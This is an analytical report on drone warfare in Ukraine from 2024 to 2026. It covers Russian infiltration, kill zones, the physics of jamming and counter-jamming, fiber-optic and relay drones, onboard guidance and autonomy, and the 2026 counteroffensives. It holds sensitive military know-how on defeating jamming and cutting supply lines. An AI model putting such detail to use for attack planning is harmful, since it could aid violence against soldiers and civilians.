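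Infiltration became the main Russian method of attack. Two to five soldiers walk toward the Ukrainian lines, often holding sheets that hide their body heat from thermal cameras. A command post follows them by drone and directs them by radio to a hiding place, where they wait with several days' supplies. As more groups arrive, they can cut off Ukrainian positions or attack them from behind. Ukrainian drone crews have to search the ground near their own lines, which helps the Russians locate the crews.

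Infiltrators have their best chance in bad weather. The Institute for the Study of War reports a senior Ukrainian officer's estimate that no more than 10 Russians at a time could slip into Pokrovsk on a clear day, compared with 30 to 40 in rain or fog. In the autumn of 2025, Russian troops drove into the city under cover of thick fog, on motorcycles and in other vehicles.

The infiltrators succeed partly because there are few Ukrainian infantry to stop them. Ukraine was short of recruits, but it also had to spread its troops out because concentrated troops did not survive. Maurin describes two positions in the same tree line near Kotlyne. One was an open trench 80 meters long, and the Russians knew where it was. The first eight men his unit sent there were out of action within a day, and the next four within ten minutes. A few hundred meters away, six men in two hidden, covered holes held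 out for ten days. This is only one case, but it shows why commanders spread out small groups, leaving gaps that infiltrators look for.

Russia also learned to attack Ukraine's drone defense. In the summer of 2024 it began forming Rubikon, a specialized drone organization whose crews hunt Ukrainian pilots, supply drones and ground robots. Pilots were predictable targets because they have to stay still while flying their drones and their signals reveal their position. These attacks pushed Ukrainian crews back from the front, which shortened their reach over the Russian side.

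Glide bombs caused much of the heavier destruction, including to buildings and the tree lines where drone crews hide. These are ordinary bombs fitted with wings and satellite guidance, which aircraft can release from a distance. Russia dropped more than 3,500 in November 2025, according to CEPA.

Equipment losses suggest that these changes narrowed the defender's advantage. CSIS found that Russia lost nearly five fighting vehicles for each Ukrainian one around the time it captured Avdiivka, and about two by May 2025. CEPA, citing the analysis site Oryx, reports that Ukraine's equipment losses began to exceed Russia's during 2025. This was partly because Russia was sending fewer vehicles forward, but a Ukrainian officer also pointed to Russian attacks on vehicles and supply lines far behind the front.

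### Pokrovsk and Huliaipole

Russia combined these methods at Pokrovsk, where it committed 170,000 to 220,000 troops. From spring 2025, its drones attacked the supply routes, so Ukrainian reinforcements had to come on foot and arrived slowly. Around 40 Rubikon crews, at least half of those that had fought in Kursk, moved to the area. Infiltrators then entered through the gaps, and by late October at least 250 Russians were fighting inside the city. Russia finished capturing it in January 2026.

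The supply problem was worse where the enemy had advanced on both sides of a town. On a straight front, a road to the rear leaves the range of most enemy drones after 15 or 20 kilometers. A road out of a pocket may stay within range for much longer, because every point in a pocket 20 kilometers wide is within 10 kilometers of the enemy. An attacker can therefore force a defender out by gaining a little ground on the flanks, without storming the town.

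This explains why Russia could take ground but not break through. Vehicles sent to exploit a gap would have had to cross the kill zone that the infantry had crossed on foot, and Ukrainian crews farther back would still have been flying drones. In August 2025 Russian infiltrators penetrated deeply near Dobropillia, northwest of Pokrovsk, but Ukraine reversed most of the advance during the autumn.

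Watling argues that Russia also gained less than its drones and bombs had made possible because it trained its infantry poorly and did little to support them. In 2025, some Ukrainian units attacked more carefully, spending five to ten days cutting off a single sector's supplies and destroying its drone crews before sending in armored vehicles and infantry. Two commanders estimated losses of 5 to 10 percent in successful attacks of this kind and up to 50 percent in unsuccessful attacks that did not use the method. Comparing successes with failures exaggerates the method's advantage, but the attacks show that an army could take ground inside the kill zone slowly and with tolerable losses.

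At Huliaipole, in the southern region of Zaporizhzhia, Russia advanced about four times as fast as at Pokrovsk. After months of Russian attacks on the highways and railways that supplied the sector, the defense suddenly gave way in places in mid-November 2025. The CSIS average for Huliaipole covers only two months after that preparation, whereas the Pokrovsk average includes almost two years of failed assaults and pauses, so the comparison overstates the difference. Even at its fastest, the Huliaipole advance was less than a twentieth as fast as Ukraine's 2022 attack at Kharkiv. But Huliaipole suggests that a thin defense under long attack from the air can weaken gradually and then lose ground quickly.

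### Kursk

The main exception to the slow pace of these years was Ukraine's offensive into Kursk, which began on August 6, 2024. Ukrainian troops advanced about 30 kilometers in three weeks, while drones already covered the front in Donetsk.

Surprise worked because Russia had not prepared to defend that stretch of border. A kill zone requires drone crews, antennas, dugouts and stocks of drones in the right place. Teams cannot redeploy quickly, since a reconnaissance team's equipment can weigh up to 1.5 tons. Russia used only a limited number of fiber-optic drones against Ukrainian armored vehicles early in the operation. Satellites and drones may well have shown some signs of a buildup, but Russian commanders either missed them or failed to act in time. As at Kharkiv in 2022, sensors were of little use without forces ready to respond.

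Ukraine then had to defend a pocket inside Russia, with the supply problem that Pokrovsk's defenders would later face. Russia brought in more troops and drone crews, and by early 2025 improved fiber-optic drones were helping repel Ukrainian armored attacks. Many sources on both sides credit Rubikon with the recapture of Sudzha, the town at the center of the pocket, because its drones had cut the supply roads. By the end of March Russia had pushed the Ukrainians out of most of the territory they had taken.

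Kursk fits poorly with a forecast of defense dominance. Ukraine's attack succeeded, and when Russia counterattacked, drones helped drive out the Ukrainian defenders. The episode fits a narrower claim, that drones favor whichever side can supply its own troops while cutting off supplies to the enemy's. That side is often the defender, who has had time to prepare routes and positions, but a defender in a narrow pocket can lose the advantage.

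## Jamming, countermeasures and the move toward autonomy

The kill zone depends on radio links between pilots and drones. A pilot who loses contact with a drone usually loses the drone, so both armies have invested heavily in electronic warfare, which means jamming, deceiving or locating an enemy's radio links, navigation and radar. Jamming caused many of each side's drones to fail and made some of the West's most accurate shells ineffective. It did not restore movement to the front, partly because engineers kept finding ways to steer drones despite jamming. By late 2026 some drones could finish an attack without any link to a pilot.

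### How jamming works

An FPV drone needs two radio links. One carries the pilot's commands to the drone, and the other carries video back. A jammer transmits noise on the frequency of one of these links. The noise does not damage the equipment, but if it is much stronger than the real signal when it reaches the receiver, the receiver can no longer pick the signal out.

Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so jamming becomes more effective as a drone flies away from its pilot and toward the jammer. If the pilot's transmitter and the jammer are equally powerful, a drone 8 kilometers from the pilot and 2 kilometers from the jammer receives noise 16 times as strong as its commands. At 9 kilometers and 1 kilometer, the noise is 81 times as strong. Hills, antennas and altitude change these ratios, but a drone is generally most vulnerable to jamming just before it hits, because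 jammers are usually near the things they protect.

Satellite guidance is easier to disrupt. A GPS receiver works out its position by timing signals from satellites about 20,000 kilometers up, and those signals are extremely faint when they arrive. A modest transmitter on the ground can drown them out or imitate them. The Washington Post, which obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments in 2024, described Russian jamming as a cone rising from the ground that puts any guided munition or aircraft passing through it at risk. A shell that loses GPS keeps flying but becomes less accurate. A Ukrainian official told the newspaper that a rocket fired at a pontoon bridge, for example, falls in the water if it lands 10 meters off.

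### Effects on drones and guided shells

In the spring of 2023, Watling and Reynolds put Ukraine's drone losses at about 10,000 a month. Russia then had roughly one major jamming system for every 10 kilometers of front and used these systems mostly against drones. The loss estimate does not separate drones lost to jamming from those lost to gunfire, breakdowns or pilot error.

The share of FPV drones that reach their targets is a more useful measure than losses, because pilots fly them into their targets. In a later RUSI paper, from February 2025, Watling and Reynolds estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill. At those rates, a crew would need on average two and a half to five drones for each one that arrived.

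Ukraine's own counts suggest something similar. After the whole army adopted Delta in 2025, the system verified roughly 65,000 hits a month, while Ukrainian forces used more than 200,000 drones a month. That is about one verified hit for every three drones. The comparison is crude, since bomber drones fly many missions and several drones may hit one vehicle. It also doesn't separate misses caused by jamming from other misses. But forces can tolerate these failure rates when drones are cheap, which helps explain why jamming thinned the kill zone without removing it.

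Guided shells are expensive, and jamming hurt them more. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that the hit rate of the American Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, fell from 70 percent to 6 percent within six weeks as Russia adapted, according to the Isegoria blog post *the peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024). The Ukrainian assessment put the rate at over 50 percent in early 2023 and under 10 percent several months later, with the caveat that gunners had fired far fewer shells by then and observers had not seen many of them land. The two accounts differ on the starting point and speed of the decline, but both put the final rate below 10 percent. On Patt's figures, a target that once took one or two shells would take about 17.

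The JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, had a more uneven record. Ukraine received it in February 2023, and within weeks bombs were missing by 65 feet to three quarters of a mile. Leaked American documents suggested that Russian jamming was affecting it, according to RUSI's *Jamming JDAM*. The United States and the manufacturers delivered a more resistant version in May. Russia then added countermeasures, and the hit rate reached a low in July. Even so, more than 60 percent of the bombs hit their targets for much of the year.

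Ukrainian officials disagreed about how well HIMARS rockets still worked. One said they had become "completely ineffective" by the war's second year, while others still considered them effective, although jamming could push them 50 feet or more off target. Both views could be right, depending on the target, since a rocket 50 feet off course would miss a bridge but may still damage a fuel depot. In January 2024 Ukraine's command asked for older unguided cluster rockets, which jamming cannot affect and which scatter bomblets over a wide area.

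Some weapons held up better against jamming. Nearly 90 percent of GBU-39 small bombs hit, but Ukraine received them only in November 2023 and had prepared the last of the assessments by April 2024. That record covers at most five months, which is short given that Excalibur also did well at first. Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile is less vulnerable to losing GPS because it has two other navigation methods, including matching the terrain below to a stored map.

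### New frequencies

The simplest answer to jamming was to change frequency. In 2023 most FPV drones used two bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. Molloy reports that during 2024 and 2025 the range widened to between 300 and 1,200 megahertz. A wider range forces jammers to cover more frequencies. A jammer that covers ten times as much of the spectrum with the same total power has a tenth as much power for each frequency, which cuts its reach by a factor of about three. A truck that had been safe within 300 meters of its jammer would then be safe only within about 95 meters.

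Armies can add more jammers, but Molloy found that the jammers along the front still did not cover the whole frequency range in 2026. Drone pilots therefore gained a lasting advantage over jammers by changing frequencies, though not over the other army's pilots, who could do the same. The sources do not establish which side changed first. Any single new frequency probably worked for only a few weeks. Patt told Congress that a new weapon performs at its peak for about two weeks before countermeasures appear, though the remark was about weapons in general.

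Some crews also moved from analog to digital video links, which are much harder to intercept or jam because they can hop between frequencies. The change was incomplete because FPV pilots need a picture with almost no delay. As late as August 2025, the Ukrainian operators Watling interviewed mostly preferred analog video.

### Fiber-optic cable

A fiber-optic drone unreels a glass fiber about as thin as a human hair as it flies. Commands and video travel through the fiber, so there is no radio link to jam and no radio signal that could warn the troops ahead.

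A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that the company built its first fiber-optic drone in 2022 but could not afford the cable, which cost 1,000 dollars for 500 meters, or 40,000 dollars for 20 kilometers. Russia was the first side known to use such drones at the front. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash, documented them on March 7, 2024. Ukraine reproduced the idea a week later but built up large-scale production from nothing only during 2024 and 2025. Russia's lead in numbers therefore seems to have lasted about a year, long enough for its fiber-optic drones to help cut the roads into the Ukrainian pocket in Kursk.

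The advantage over jammers has lasted much longer. More than two years after Beskrestnov's report, no electronic countermeasure could break the link, and the drones were flying farther. Their usual range was 15 to 25 kilometers in January 2026. By mid-year, some flights had reportedly reached 40 to 50 kilometers, and Russia was said to be working toward 65.

The cable also allowed new tactics. Radio-controlled drones lose contact inside buildings and underground, but a fiber-optic drone can follow a corridor or go down stairs into a basement where soldiers used to be safe. A crew can also land one beside a road and wait for a vehicle. One soldier told Molloy that crews often sent a single fiber-optic drone ahead to find and destroy the jamming station so the rest of the FPV drones could follow. A few expensive fiber-optic drones can therefore let crews use many cheaper radio-controlled ones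 in an area that was jammed.

The fiber spool is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive and turns less easily. In the woods of Kursk, Russian pilots had to slow down to keep the cable from snagging, and Ukrainian soldiers shot many of the drones with shotguns. Soldiers in the open have little time to shoot, because a drone flying at 60 kilometers per hour covers the last 300 meters in 18 seconds. Around Pokrovsk, so much used fiber lay on the ground that it wrapped around the wheels and axles of vehicles and stopped them. Ukraine also hung nets over supply roads, which work against any small drone, whether controlled by radio or fiber.

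### Relays and satellite links

Another option is to shorten the radio link. A second drone hovering between the pilot and the target can relay the signal. In the earlier example, the jammer was 2 kilometers from the attacking drone and the pilot was 8 kilometers away, so the noise was 16 times as strong as the commands. A relay 2 kilometers from the attacking drone, transmitting at the same power, would make the commands as strong as the noise. Russia's Molniya drones can also carry a smaller FPV drone partway and release it.

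Some drones carry SIM cards for Ukrainian mobile networks, so operators can steer them over the mobile internet. Ukraine can't easily jam these drones without cutting off its own citizens' mobile service.

Both sides used relays between 2024 and 2026, and it is unclear when either gained from them. Relays appear to have remained useful throughout, perhaps because they are more a way of arranging drones than a single device with one weakness.

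Satellite links offered far greater range. By early 2026 Russia was putting terminals for Starlink, the American satellite internet service, on long-range drones. A pilot could then see through the camera of a drone far behind the front and change its target in flight, which is not possible with an ordinary cruise missile. Zagorodnyuk considers this a new category of weapon.

In February 2026 Ukraine succeeded in restricting this use. It is uncertain how long Russia had benefited by then. The advantage ended unusually abruptly because a single company, SpaceX, owns Starlink and can control which terminals connect. Jamming makes a weapon less effective in one sector after another, whereas losing access to a service can affect every drone that relies on it at once. Ukraine has a similar weakness. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, a June 2026 analysis by Horowitz,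 Dumbacher and Kahn for the Council on Foreign Relations, names Starlink among the suppliers whose reliability is in doubt.

### Onboard guidance

The remaining option was to fly the last part of the route without the link. With onboard guidance, a pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen. The software then tracks the marked part of the image from frame to frame and steers toward it, even if jamming cuts the connection. Because jamming is usually strongest close to the target, a short stretch of independent flight can turn a miss into a hit. At 60 kilometers per hour, a drone that loses its connection a kilometer from the target has to track it for one minute.

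In August 2025 this kind of tracking, commonly called "pixel lock," still worked badly. An experienced Ukrainian weapons officer told Watling that pilots who could keep their video feed would never use it, because it made drones far less effective against most targets. It was useful against air defense systems, other drones and jamming antennas, which have fairly regular outlines, unlike soldiers crouching among trees.

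By 2026 the reports were much more favorable. Horowitz and colleagues describe the TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law. After a human chooses the target, it can continue the attack by itself if the link fails. That autumn a soldier quoted by Vasyl Martyshchenko, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. No operator anymore"), called the new software "super" because it could detect a target from a kilometer away that the pilot might not see, and then guide the drone toward it.

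Software may well have improved that much in a year, but the two accounts are not strictly comparable, because one is an officer's overall judgment and the other a single user's enthusiasm. Comparing hit rates with and without the software, under the same jamming, would settle the matter. No such comparison is public, so it is hard to say which side has gained more. Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reported in October that both armies were using AI-powered drones.

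### Many firms against central programs

Ukraine and Russia organize this competition differently. Zagorodnyuk describes the Ukrainian system as bottom-up, with hundreds of firms and volunteer groups working directly with combat units. Many units run their own workshops, stock components and modify their drones, often with the pilots' help. Successful modifications spread through personal contacts and messaging groups instead of through headquarters. The most competitive firms are in constant touch with the soldiers who use their products.

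The Russian state chooses what to develop and then mass-produces it. Rubikon applied the same approach to drone crews, whom commanders could send to whichever sector mattered most. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) found that Russia's new drones and tactics were together helping its forces advance on key Ukrainian towns.

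The development of fiber-optic drones suggests what each system does well. A Ukrainian firm had the idea in 2022 but no cheap cable or large buyer. Russia was the first to use the drones at the front and had more of them for about a year. But this is one case, and the evidence comes partly from a manufacturer's account of its own invention. Ukraine's variety also has drawbacks. Units have to maintain many incompatible models, which Ukrainians call a "zoo of drones," and the country's industry has begun to standardize. A drone operator told Molloy that the aim was to spread what works in one unit across the whole force, which suggests this did not happen automatically.

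Neither side can keep an invention to itself for long, partly because both armies buy from China. The Ukrainian manufacturer got its fiber spools there, "same as Russia." Horowitz and colleagues report that China's share of the components in Ukraine's drones fell from nearly all in the war's first year to around 38 percent by 2025. Molloy, however, finds almost total dependence on China for magnets, motors and processors.

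### How long an advantage lasts

Estimates of the pace of adaptation range from days to a year, largely because they measure different things. Zagorodnyuk says that Ukrainian design changes take months, weeks or sometimes days. Molloy gives four to six weeks for a major modification to a long-range drone, with smaller changes in between, and much less time for FPV drones. CEPA's *What Makes Ukrainian Defense Technology So Effective* also describes design cycles of weeks. These are all times to change a product, and they are a poor guide to how long it stays effective.

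The best evidence of how long weapons stay effective against countermeasures is the record of individual weapons. Excalibur lost most of its accuracy within a period of six weeks to several months. Russia degraded the first version of JDAM within a few weeks. The Americans took about three months to deliver a better version, and Russia made that one less effective within about two more months. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post in 2024 that they expected the weapons then working well to become less effective within a year. Fiber-optic drones are the exception, having been immune to jamming for more than two years.

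The difference seems to arise because a jammer that affects one GPS-guided weapon can affect others, and Russia already had many such jammers. Neither Russia nor Ukraine could retune its electronic warfare equipment to stop a drone controlled through a fiber-optic cable, so both had to use physical defenses such as shotguns and nets, which protect one soldier or one road at a time.

Commentators' judgments of who was ahead changed almost as quickly as the technology. In December 2025, Kirichenko's *Russia has learned from Ukraine and is now winning the drone war* put Russia ahead. About half a year later, Kirichenko's *From Moscow to Crimea, Ukraine is winning the drone war against Russia* described the advantage shifting to Ukraine. The lead may have changed hands, or neither side may have been far ahead and each article may have reflected the most recent innovations.

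AI may shorten these cycles further by speeding up design. Poda (2026), in *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine*, cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that Russian operators are handing entire espionage and weapons workflows to AI agents. Ukrainian engineers can use similar tools, so faster design need not favor either side.

### How autonomous the war is

In late 2026 people still made most of the decisions in drone warfare. A pilot generally steered one radio or fiber-optic FPV drone at a time. In April Zagorodnyuk wrote that fully autonomous weapons were immature and often performed below expectations, and that "much of the 'intelligence' behind drone warfare is still human." One of Molloy's interviewees said there were substantial legal barriers to letting drones choose and attack targets. Another said that every maker of interceptor drones was working toward full autonomy,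 but none had reached it.

Autonomy had spread furthest in the final approach, after a person has chosen the target. Software that spots targets the pilot has not seen goes further, even if a person must approve the attack, because the pilot then judges what the software has found. A tired pilot with a few seconds to decide may approve nearly everything.

Ukrainian forces have also run small trials of swarms. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations, usually with three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs. Humans chose the target, and the software let the drones decide among themselves when to strike.

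Whether any weapon in Ukraine selects its own targets depends partly on what counts as selecting. A mine explodes under whoever steps on it, with no human deciding at that moment. Some of the one-way attack drones that Watling describes in 2025 could steer toward the radio or radar emissions of their intended target. This is narrower than a free search, because a person had already decided what kind of emitter to attack and roughly where. Poda reported in November 2026 that AI had helped Russian drones pick their own targets. That is the clearest statement that such weapons are in use, but it doesn't specify how many there are or how much discretion they have.

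The move toward autonomy is less in doubt. Fuchs (2026) reports in *KI am Schlachtfeld*, an Austrian newspaper article from November, that drones on both sides increasingly fly with the help of AI. The headline includes the quotation "we are at the turning point." Kakissis reports that Ukraine's President Zelenskyy warned in October that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027. Ukraine is itself advancing the technology, and UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* is about how a country at war should weigh survival against ethics.

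The war produced the numbers of machines forecast before 2022, but not most of the cooperation between them that Scharre's definition of a swarm required. People do most of the coordinating, through Delta and by talking to each other. O'Hanlon expected swarms to mature by 2040, and nothing so far contradicts that date.

This difference matters for the old argument that swarms would overwhelm a defense by arriving all at once. If every drone needs a pilot, 30 drones attacking together need 30 pilots and 30 clear radio channels in the same small area, where the signals interfere with each other. Sending drones one after another is far easier, and both armies mostly do that. Cheap drones therefore watched and harassed a whole front for years without delivering the sudden, concentrated blow that Scharre had in mind. Reliable cooperation between drones would remove that limit and help whichever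 side most needed to strike everywhere at once.

### Does jamming help the attacker?

One argument holds that jamming should help attackers, because drones make movement so dangerous and an army that can jam them for an hour can move again. According to Watling, the better Ukrainian assault units jam heavily just before and during an assault to keep Russian drones away and slow Russian targeting.

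Jamming also disrupts the attacker's own equipment. An attacker who floods a sector with noise can hardly use radio-controlled drones there, and has to rely on unguided artillery while sending drones against targets farther back. Even the jammers on a single platoon's vehicles can block that platoon's radios, and Watling found that poor coordination can make a whole operation fail.

Hammes argued the opposite in 2021, predicting that defenders would cope better with electronic warfare because they can use cables and the power grid. The physics supports this, because doubling the radius a jammer protects takes four times the power, which is easy to supply from a generator in a cellar but hard to supply from a buggy. Watling reports that modern jammers come in separate parts, so crews can place the antenna away from the power unit and draw electricity from a generator, a vehicle or the grid.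 A defender can also decide in advance which frequencies to leave open for friendly drones.

But a jammer reveals its position by transmitting. An attacker who watches a sector for a week can map the jammers there and destroy them just before an assault. Russian units systematically locate and attack Ukrainian jamming positions, and Ukraine has attacked Russian jammers with drones before firing HIMARS rockets. Horowitz and colleagues credit the same approach with letting Ukrainian drones fly deeper in 2026. Watling notes that some positions are too strong for a drone's small warhead to destroy and require laser-guided artillery. The defender's advantage therefore shrinks when the attacker has time and good reconnaissance.

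Cables and onboard guidance make jamming less effective for both sides, so they hurt whichever side relied more on jamming. Russian fiber-optic drones helped an attacker because they were immune to the jamming that protected Ukrainian supply roads. Such drones would help a defender just as much against vehicles that rely on jammers to cross open ground. Zagorodnyuk judges that the war's technology favors defense for now, though this may not be permanent.

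Whether autonomy favors the attacker or the defender may depend largely on which targets the software learns to recognize. The tracking that Watling described in 2025 worked best on radars, antennas and other drones, and poorly on people. An attacker could use it to destroy a defender's equipment, but the defender could not use it to stop the small groups of foot soldiers who had become Russia's main means of attack. If the software of 2026 can pick out one person under trees from a kilometer away, infiltration would become much more dangerous, and the defender would need fewer pilots to prevent it.

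## 2026: has attack become easier again?

Russia began 2026 with the initiative and finished taking Pokrovsk in January. By early December it had gained almost no ground for the year, and Ukraine had retaken land in several places, sometimes with armored vehicles. Analysts disagree about whether attackers can again cross the kill zone with bearable losses. If they can, the defensive advantage of the previous two years may have been temporary.

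### Winter and spring

Ukraine's first attack of the year began no later than January 29 around Oleksandrivka, near the point where the Donetsk, Dnipropetrovsk and Zaporizhzhia regions meet. By one account, Ukrainian troops retook 78 square miles (about 200 square kilometers) over five days in February, a daily rate roughly three times Russia's average in 2025. According to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), Ukraine took more ground than it lost in the last two weeks of February, for the first time since summer 2023.

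On February 1, SpaceX cut off Russian units' access to Starlink. ISW considers this a catalyst rather than the main cause of Ukraine's success, because Ukraine had planned and started the attack before the cutoff. The timing shows that Ukraine was not counting on the cutoff, but the attack might still have gained much less without it.

The fighting around Oleksandrivka probably also led Russia to move elite airborne and naval infantry units there from Pokrovsk and Dobropillia, where it was preparing its main offensive of the year. In April Russia lost a net 116 square kilometers.

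| Period | Russia's net change (km²) | Per day (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | about +4,800 | +13.2 |
| January–April 2025 | about +1,170 | +9.8 |
| January–April 2026 | about +350 | +2.9 |
| April 2026 | −116 | −3.9 |
| October 2026 | −27 | −0.9 |
| November 2026 | under +20 | under +0.7 |

All of these figures come from ISW or follow from its figures. They leave out areas where Russian infiltrators were present without controlling the ground. Including those areas raises the rate to about 4.6 square kilometers a day for January 1 to May 21, still less than half the rate a year earlier. In May ISW thought it conceivable that Russia's advance could fall to zero within years, or even months, and it did so four months later. By early November, Russia had gained about 120 square kilometers since the start of the year, a thirtieth of its gain the year before, according to 15min's *Vos 120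 kv. kilometrų nuo metų pradžios* (2026) ("Only 120 square kilometers since the start of the year").

### How mid-range strikes prepare an advance

Mid-range strikes are drone attacks on targets roughly 30 to 300 kilometers behind the front, mostly beyond the reach of FPV drones. Ukraine used them in 2026 to weaken Russian sectors, partly to prepare for ground attacks. ISW's account suggests a sequence, although the steps overlapped in practice.

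Ukraine first attacked air defenses, because a slow drone cannot patrol a road for long if radars and missiles cover it. The Dutch open-source project Oryx confirmed that Ukraine destroyed 77 Russian surface-to-air missile systems and 23 radar stations in 2025. ISW found visual evidence of at least 107 further strikes on such targets between November 2025 and May 2026.

Drones could then attack supplies. Ukraine introduced the Hornet, a cheap American-made attack drone with a range of 150 kilometers. Russian military bloggers say it uses AI and Starlink and resists jamming. In May, footage showed drones hitting tanker trucks more than 100 kilometers from the front. Russian sources reported attacks more than 160 kilometers behind the front, on the highway that connects Russia with Crimea through Mariupol. Other drones hit at least ten freight trains and rail fuel tankers in March and April.

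Geolocated footage from May confirms strikes on at least 35 trucks and other vehicles near highways, few enough for an army of hundreds of thousands to replace. Having to avoid the drones probably hurts Russia more than these losses do. On May 21 the occupation governor of Kherson restricted civilian trucks on the road to Crimea, and ISW expects Russian supply bases to move farther back.

Drones can cut a sector's supplies by forcing depots farther from the front, even if they hit no trucks. In a hypothetical sector, ten trucks can each drive 240 kilometers a day. From a depot 40 kilometers behind the front, each truck makes three round trips, and the sector gets 30 loads. If drones force the depot back to 120 kilometers, each truck makes one round trip, and the sector gets 10 loads, a drop of two thirds.

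Drone crews and jamming teams probably suffer early when supplies are cut, because they use up drones, batteries and fuel every day. Meduza (2026) describes this happening in Operation Vivaldi, Ukraine's autumn offensive north of Sloviansk. Ukrainian forces first choked off supplies to the drone operators and electronic warfare crews of Russia's 20th Combined Arms Army, and assault troops then moved in from the west, north and south.

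Ukraine also attacks the crews directly. It reported striking 117 drone launch positions in one 24-hour period in May. The Starlink cutoff helped with this too, because Russian pilots had to switch to antennas that were easier to spot.

The last step is to put many drones over the chosen sector at once. A Russian blogger claimed that Ukraine sent 300 to 400 drones into a small area 20 kilometers deep during the February attacks. A Ukrainian official put Ukraine's advantage across the whole front at only 1.3 strike drones to one, so it could dominate a sector only by concentrating its drones there.

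Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion formula helps explain why suppressing the defender's drone crews opens up a front. As in fog, attackers can gather in larger groups again, so a thin line may no longer hold.

Ukraine's method is largely the one Russia used at Pokrovsk in 2025, with more range. Russia's version began to lose effectiveness late that year, after Ukraine started hunting the pilots of Russia's Rubikon drone organization. ISW expects Russia to find a way to counter Ukraine's version too. One Russian blogger thought in the spring that this was unlikely within six to 12 months, or before about November 2026 to May 2027. Mid-range strikes also help defenders, because infiltrators need supplies too, so a lasting advantage in them would not necessarily make attacking easier in general.

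### Armored vehicles in the kill zone

ISW's strongest evidence for a new phase is that Ukrainian armored vehicles were operating in the kill zone. In March 2026, vehicles near Oleksandrivka got 19 kilometers past previously observed Russian positions. In May, others got at least two to five kilometers past such positions near Borova, in the Kharkiv region. ISW thought the May attacks were too recent to judge.

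The 19 kilometers is how far vehicles went, which can be much farther than the army then holds and supplies. ISW calls the front "pointillist," meaning that small Russian and Ukrainian positions are mixed together with gaps between them. A vehicle can travel a long way through these gaps without breaking a solid line, but it still has to survive the drones, which few vehicles did in 2025.

ISW overstates the change when it writes that bringing vehicles this close was "categorically impossible in 2025." Watling described Ukrainian units that year sending in armored vehicles after isolating a sector for five to ten days, and Russian troops drove into Pokrovsk under fog. In 2026, Ukraine sent vehicles in more often and they got farther.

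ISW argues that an attacker has to suppress enemy drones and artillery locally and temporarily, so that a protected area moves forward with the troops. Moving this protection is harder than creating it. After 15 kilometers, vehicles come within range of Russian crews that were too far back to reach them at the start. The attacker must have found and hit those crews too, or must bring up its own drone teams, which cannot redeploy quickly.

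### Summer and autumn

During the summer, Ukrainian forces in the Zaporizhzhia region spent months wearing down Russian defenses and then advanced in small groups, according to Meduza. Ukraine also claims to have gained 875 square kilometers and 37 settlements in a ten-month, two-stage operation called *Kyt* ("Whale"), according to h.ua's news digest *У листопаді 2026 року Росія втратила рекордні 68 104 військових* (2026) ("In November 2026 Russia lost a record 68,104 soldiers").

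Ukraine's claim to have retaken 875 square kilometers is hard to reconcile with the map, which shows a net Russian gain of about 120 over most of the year. For both figures to be right, Russia must have taken around 1,000 elsewhere. This is possible, but the Ukrainian total may also include places where its troops only cleared out infiltrators.

Russia's main target was the Fortress Belt, a chain of fortified cities in Donetsk that includes Sloviansk, Kramatorsk, Druzhkivka and Kostiantynivka. Russian troops north of Lyman were trying to reach the Siverskyi Donets River opposite Sloviansk, to outflank the belt from the north. Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps responded with Operation Vivaldi. The corps's commander, Andriy Biletsky, said it had been preparing the operation since May.

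In mid-September Biletsky announced that the first of four phases was nearly complete and that Russian units had been driven back across the Chornyi Zherebets, a small river. Meduza's *Ukraine's 'Operation Vivaldi' pushed Russian forces back around Lyman in the Donbas* (2026) found that footage showed the Russian position getting worse but did not confirm the retreat across the river. When the operation ended in October, Ukraine claimed to have retaken 277 square kilometers and hit 8,000 Russian soldiers (Stanovych, 2026, *Ukraine blocks Russia from outflanking its fortress cities in Donbas*). Without a figure for Ukrainian losses, we can't tell whether they were low for the ground gained.

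Vivaldi's speed depends on the start date. Meduza puts the depth of the advance at 10 to 15 kilometers. Averaged over the five and a half months from the beginning of May, that is about 60 to 90 meters a day, close to Russia's rate at Pokrovsk. If nearly all of the advance happened from September on, the rate was about 230 to 340 meters a day, close to Russia's at Huliaipole.

Russia then pressed toward Sloviansk from the east. In September its infiltrators were entering a strongpoint outside the city (Thomas 2026, *Vivaldi erased Russia's Lyman pincer. Now Moscow is pushing toward Sloviansk instead*). By October Ukraine was pushing them back over the Siverskyi Donets. According to ISW, Ukraine had laid the groundwork for months, as it had at Lyman (Zoria 2026, *Ukraine reruns its Vivaldi playbook outside Kramatorsk*). The front east of Sloviansk was stable by mid-November. Zoria (2026),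 in *Ukraine stabilized the Sloviansk front after months of Russian offensives*, attributes this to reinforcements and a new commander, neither of which depends on new weapons.

Dobropillia was the exception, although Russia used months of attrition and infiltration there too. In September Russia claimed to have encircled the town, which ISW disputed. In October it lost more ground than it gained in every sector except Sumy and Zaporizhzhia, but it kept the initiative around Dobropillia. Cole reports ISW's view that taking the town would not lead to a sweeping advance, though Russia could push north from it to cut the supply roads to Kramatorsk.

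At the end of November, Jomini of the West considered it very likely (80 to 95 percent) that Russia's autumn offensive in Donbas had culminated, meaning it no longer had the strength to continue. Within a week, recorded ground attacks had dropped from 179 a day to 147. Probably no Russian assault groups remained in Dobropillia, and the nearest Russian-held ground was 1.4 kilometers from the road north.

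That road is still dangerous. Most FPV kills in 2025 occurred within 3 kilometers of the forward Ukrainian positions. The other main road, to Kramatorsk, also has 8.8 kilometers within 3 kilometers of Russian-held ground. Russia can disrupt both roads without taking them.

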